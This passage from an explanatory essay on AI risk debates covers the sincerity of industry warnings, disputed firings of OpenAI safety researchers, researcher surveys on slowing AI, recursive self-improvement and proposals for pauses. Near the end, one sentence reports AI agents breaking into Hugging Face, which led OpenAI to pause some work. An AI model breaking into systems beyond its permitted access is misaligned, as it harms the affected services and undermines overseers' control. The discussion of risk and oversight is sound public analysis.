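Three TechCrunch editors discussed whether the warnings were sincere, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported their views in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought that many researchers and executives might be worried, but that their stories of models escaping control also worked as a boast, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. She suspected that investors might even value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents suggested companies had not fully mastered their own models, and did not look like carefully packaged publicity.

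LeCun thinks the warnings are bad for business because they terrify the public. He calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Korosec could both be right, since the same warning can impress investors and frighten voters.

The advertising theory fits an executive's talk about the enormous power of a forthcoming model better than it fits Hubinger's post, since a company that wants to look dependable would be very unlikely to announce that it has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The theory also can't explain where the fear came from. Shane Legg was describing the danger before DeepMind had anything to sell, and safety staff at OpenAI gave high estimates of the risk in 2021, before ChatGPT.

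Coxon is even less likely to be warning about AI to promote a company. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he says that he no longer has "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to raise their price. Anthony Ha, the third TechCrunch editor, also thought that Coxon differed from executives who talk about AI risk, because he had given up his job over his opinion.

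Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The Financial Times reported that some staff at frontier companies had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. This too is evidence that the fear is sincere, though not that it is justified. LeCun says that adherents of effective altruism at AI companies suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions.

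A subtler charge is that companies talk about danger to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Suppose a safety law required tests that cost $50 million for each new model. A company worth $1 trillion could easily pay, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money testing one model. The large company might welcome the law because it would be a much heavier burden on smaller rivals.

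This incentive gives outsiders a good reason to examine any rule that a large company proposes. But some warnings call for measures that would hurt the largest companies most. In November, Christiano said these companies should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Stopping would slow down the leaders and give others a chance to catch up. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun heads his own company, AMI Labs, which would benefit if the public feared AI less and governments regulated it less.

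### Reasons for insiders to stay calm, or quiet

Money can also discourage worry. An engineer whose shares will make her rich if she stays another year has a strong reason not to conclude that her work might kill people. She may sincerely find the reassuring arguments more persuasive, or avoid thinking about the subject.

Leaving might also be expensive for her, as it was for Coxon. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. Some people with the same fears may be waiting for their own shares to vest before they resign.

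If the most frightened people resign, the remaining staff will be calmer on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. The opposite happens when worried people join a company in the hope of making its models safer, as Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's board. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between companies.

However, people who stay may also be worried. Marks explained that companies keep building systems they fear because of commercial pressure and because they expect less responsible competitors to build them otherwise. Whether or not this reasoning is sound, it allows people to work on AI while believing it could kill everyone. Coxon had heard the same reasoning and thought it sometimes involved "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China.

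Financial interest is therefore more useful for judging particular statements than for deciding which side is right. Coxon's warning cost him money, and Hubinger admitted something unflattering about his employer's work, so both are probably sincere. An executive who says that the technology is dangerous and that his own company is the safest to build it deserves more suspicion, because both claims help the company.

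### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to consider what might happen if they speak out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

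The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

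Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared, what they had permission to share, and how the company had treated similar cases. A company needs to protect some secrets, including ones that would be dangerous if they leaked. But outside testing requires staff to tell testers things the public doesn't know, and employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may say less.

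The dismissals could discourage OpenAI's staff from voicing concerns even if the company's account is entirely accurate. A worried employee who reads that three safety researchers have lost their jobs may decide to keep quiet without knowing the details. Since the dismissals, silence from OpenAI's staff has been weaker evidence that they aren't worried.

Hubinger and Marks had said alarming things in public a month earlier, and Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when Hall wrote about his post. Anthropic may tolerate more dissent than OpenAI, but these cases are too different to show it. Hubinger and Marks posted general opinions about the danger on social media, while the dispute at OpenAI was about how employees had handled confidential information.

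## What do AI researchers want done about advanced AI?

AI researchers largely agree with AI-risk advocates on some remedies and disagree sharply on others, and these disagreements don't follow directly from how dangerous each group thinks AI is. A recent survey suggests that researchers have moved towards the advocates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

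The figure is weak evidence unless we know who ran the survey, who was sampled, what share responded and exactly what they were asked. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different wishes. If 55% of researchers chose it, 50% might want slightly slower progress and 5% might want progress to end, or the reverse. The timing could also have affected the answers, since researchers who responded in September or October would have done so just after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the warnings that followed it.

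### More safety research, but no agreement about speed

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked in ESPAI how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The share of respondents who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found a similar share, 68%, in a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, which had a response rate of about 17%.

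The 2016 and 2022 results are the best evidence of a real change of opinion, because AI Impacts invited authors from the same two conferences both times. Zhang's team reworded many of the earlier questions, so their 68% is weaker evidence that most of the rise had happened by 2019.

The share has barely changed since then, but respondents were comparing the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount being done at the time. Someone who wanted twice as much in 2016, and got it, should have answered "about the same" in 2023. The field grew a great deal in those years, and 70% still wanted more.

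Safety research is also easy to support. AI Impacts defined it broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks rather than at making AI more capable. The definition includes tools for understanding why a program made a decision as well as research on extinction. Respondents did not have to say what society should give up to pay for the research.

Respondents disagreed much more about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

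The most popular answer was "somewhat slower" (29.9%), followed by the current speed (26.9%). Another 22.8% chose "somewhat faster", 15.6% chose "much faster" and only 4.8% chose "much slower".

Altogether, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Yet 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was in that 58%, 23% of respondents saw a danger of that size and did not want to slow down.

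Opposing a delay to advanced AI isn't necessarily careless, because researchers who agree about the danger can disagree about whether more time would help. Two researchers might both put the risk at 5%. One thinks ten more years of preparation would halve it, and the other thinks the delay would only make AI start curing diseases later.

People can also want AI to develop less quickly without fearing extinction. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew, about 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Only 3.4% of the answers about respondents' greatest worry mentioned existential risk. So more than a third of researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible but did not name existential risk as their greatest worry.

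The "more than half" of November 2026 is at least 15 points higher than ESPAI's 35% three years earlier. Some of that difference probably reflects a real rise in support for slowing down, given how much AI improved in the meantime. But ESPAI's respondents said which speed would make them most hopeful, which is not the same as favouring a policy, and they were thinking about AI progress in general, not only frontier development. Changing the form of a question moved ESPAI's own forecasts by 17 years, so a 15-point difference between two differently worded questions is weak evidence of a change in opinion. Of all these questions, only the one about safety research is similar enough across surveys to show a trend.

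### Careful development, but no halt

Respondents to the AAAI panel's survey had to choose between two priorities. About 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

The 77% is weak support for putting safety before AGI, though an AI-risk advocate might quote it that way. The choice was lopsided, because few people would say they don't mind an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Even an enthusiast who expects AGI to bring enormous benefits at little risk could sincerely pick the first option.

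In the same survey, the panel also asked whether researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until they had developed ways to control such systems fully, and 70% opposed this. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% of respondents wanted an acceptable level of risk to come first and also opposed a halt (77% plus 70%, minus 100%).

These respondents were not hostile to government. In the panel's survey, 82% thought the public should own AGI if a private company developed it. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of AI experts were more worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Researchers don't reject prohibitions on principle either. Most of Zhang's respondents opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, and most wanted machine-learning institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication.

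The AAAI result doesn't necessarily conflict with the November survey or show that opinion changed, because the questions were different. If 30% of researchers want to stop and another 25% want only to slow down, then 70% would oppose a halt and 55% would support "slowing or stopping".

### Self-improving AI

The argument about speed now centres on recursive self-improvement, I. J. Good's old idea of machines that design better machines. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) thinks the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current systems' skill at programming, mathematics and long research tasks makes it plausible. He adds that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

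In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That is much more agreement than any survey has found about extinction, but it did not extend to remedies. The interviewees disagreed about how to govern self-improvement, as well as when it might come and how far it would go. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. One would expect the opposite if researchers further from the newest systems were more alarmed.

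The 25 people interviewed were prominent, not a random sample. Krueger, a member of the interviewing team, has since argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that AI can be stopped and that the way to do it is to target the chips.

ESPAI's evidence on self-improvement is older, and its respondents were less convinced. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent thought the odds were "about even" that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research and progress becomes far faster as a result.

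Advocates sometimes claim more agreement than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins its case with "Experts agree" and then describes what the pursuit of self-improving AI "will rapidly create". Many leading researchers do agree that it is a serious risk, but in the interviews, academics and company researchers disagreed about whether anything would follow rapidly.

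### What advocates ask for

In 2015 Scott Alexander could say that nobody serious on either side wanted a ban. The range of demands is now much wider, and some come from people who work at the companies developing advanced AI.

The mildest of the recent demands is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down. The wording, which Fortune (2026) called "notably careful and slightly vague", probably helped the organisers get signatures from the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.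 John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to establish common knowledge about the "possible need" for coordination.

Others went further over the following months. On 28 September Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on the prospect of an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. On the same day Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) demanded immediate limits on the use of self-improvement.

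The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) gives the target date as 2040. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wants a pause in the training of frontier models.

Few of these demands match a question in any large survey of AI researchers, so the last column of the table gives the closest evidence.

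| Demand | Who makes it | Nearest evidence of researchers' views |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research | Almost all advocates, and some sceptics | 70% wanted more (ESPAI, 2023) |
| Tools that would allow a slowdown | Employees of frontier companies | None in these surveys |
| Limits on self-improvement | Brakel | 20 of 25 interviewees saw a severe risk, but they disagreed about governance |
| Superintelligence no earlier than 2040 | AI Futures Project | 35% preferred slower progress (ESPAI, 2023) |
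| A pause in frontier training | Hendrycks | More than half favoured slowing or stopping (November 2026) |
| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents | Signatories of the October 2025 statement | 70% opposed a halt to AGI research until full control was possible (AAAI) |

Researchers and advocates hardly differ on the items at the top of the table, but they differed widely on those at the bottom, at least in 2024 and 2025. The AAAI question is a reasonable measure of support for the October 2025 demand, because both concern stopping work until someone has solved the problem of control. It is an imperfect measure, since a researcher might be willing to build AGI but not superintelligence.

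AI researchers clearly support safety research, even though safety leaders' median estimate of the size of the danger was five times the median in ESPAI.

Advocates also disagree among themselves. When about 30 people voted in an online forum's *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, the most popular option was an immediate pause, provided it was global. Almost nobody supported a pause by one country or company alone, and there was strong opposition to never building AGI. The group was too small and self-selected to show how common these views are, but the results do show how much support for a pause can depend on whether everyone else pauses too.

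### Why oppose a pause?

Sceptical researchers mostly argue that a pause would stop useful work to prevent a danger that is remote or imaginary. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng made this case in an online discussion in April 2023, shortly after the call for a six-month pause, and both thought the public would lose a great deal if work stopped. LeCun accepted government regulation of products that use AI, but not of research. Ng thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that halting a technology they didn't understand would be terrible policy.

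LeCun has also argued that nobody can make a technology safe before knowing how it works, just as people could not have made jet engines safe before building any. This is partly right, since safety researchers learn much of what they know by experimenting on the newest models. But engineers made jet engines safe by studying the ones that failed. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that people will survive the first serious failure of advanced AI, which AI-risk advocates deny.

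Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object instead that attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and leave society badly exposed if the controls failed. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by improving defences against hackers.

Some of the most common objections to a pause don't depend on doubting the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury as replying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," which someone with a p(doom) of 50% could also say.

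Conitzer uses game theory to examine how one party should decide whether to start self-improvement when another party faces the same decision. In an invented example of this problem, two companies share a market worth 100 units. If either starts self-improvement, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 1,000 units. If only one starts and there is no catastrophe, it takes the whole market. The table gives a company's average result.

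| | Rival holds back | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 50 | −100 |
| **Company starts** | −10 | −55 |

If the rival holds back, the company does better by holding back too (50 against −10). If the rival starts, the company does better by starting (−55 against −100), because it faces the catastrophe anyway and may as well compete for the market. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that the rival will do the same.

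The company's view of the danger is the same in every cell, so its decision depends only on how far it trusts its rival. This is a good argument for the tools that the employees asked for in July, since a reliable way to check what competitors are doing could raise that trust above the threshold. It supports giving up on a pause only if nothing could make the rival hold back.

Some signs suggest that the leading companies would slow down together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier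 development on its own after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported, so at least a brief, partial pause is possible without a treaty.

The views of Chinese researchers are less clear. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the Chinese government has dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", but researchers there may not share that position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* includes a proposal to survey AI experts in the US and China about the risks they see and the remedies they find promising. The treaty researchers who suggest it expect contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but think the survey might reveal unexpected common ground. ESPAI offers a small reason for hope, since respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk than those who had studied in Europe and North America.

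Enforcement is a separate problem. When Hendrycks called for a pause at a panel in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Krueger's proposal to target chips is a partial answer. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, only a few factories can make the best ones, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide, so inspectors could monitor those instead of every programmer. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a rule about chips would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters, which strengthens Hodak's objection.
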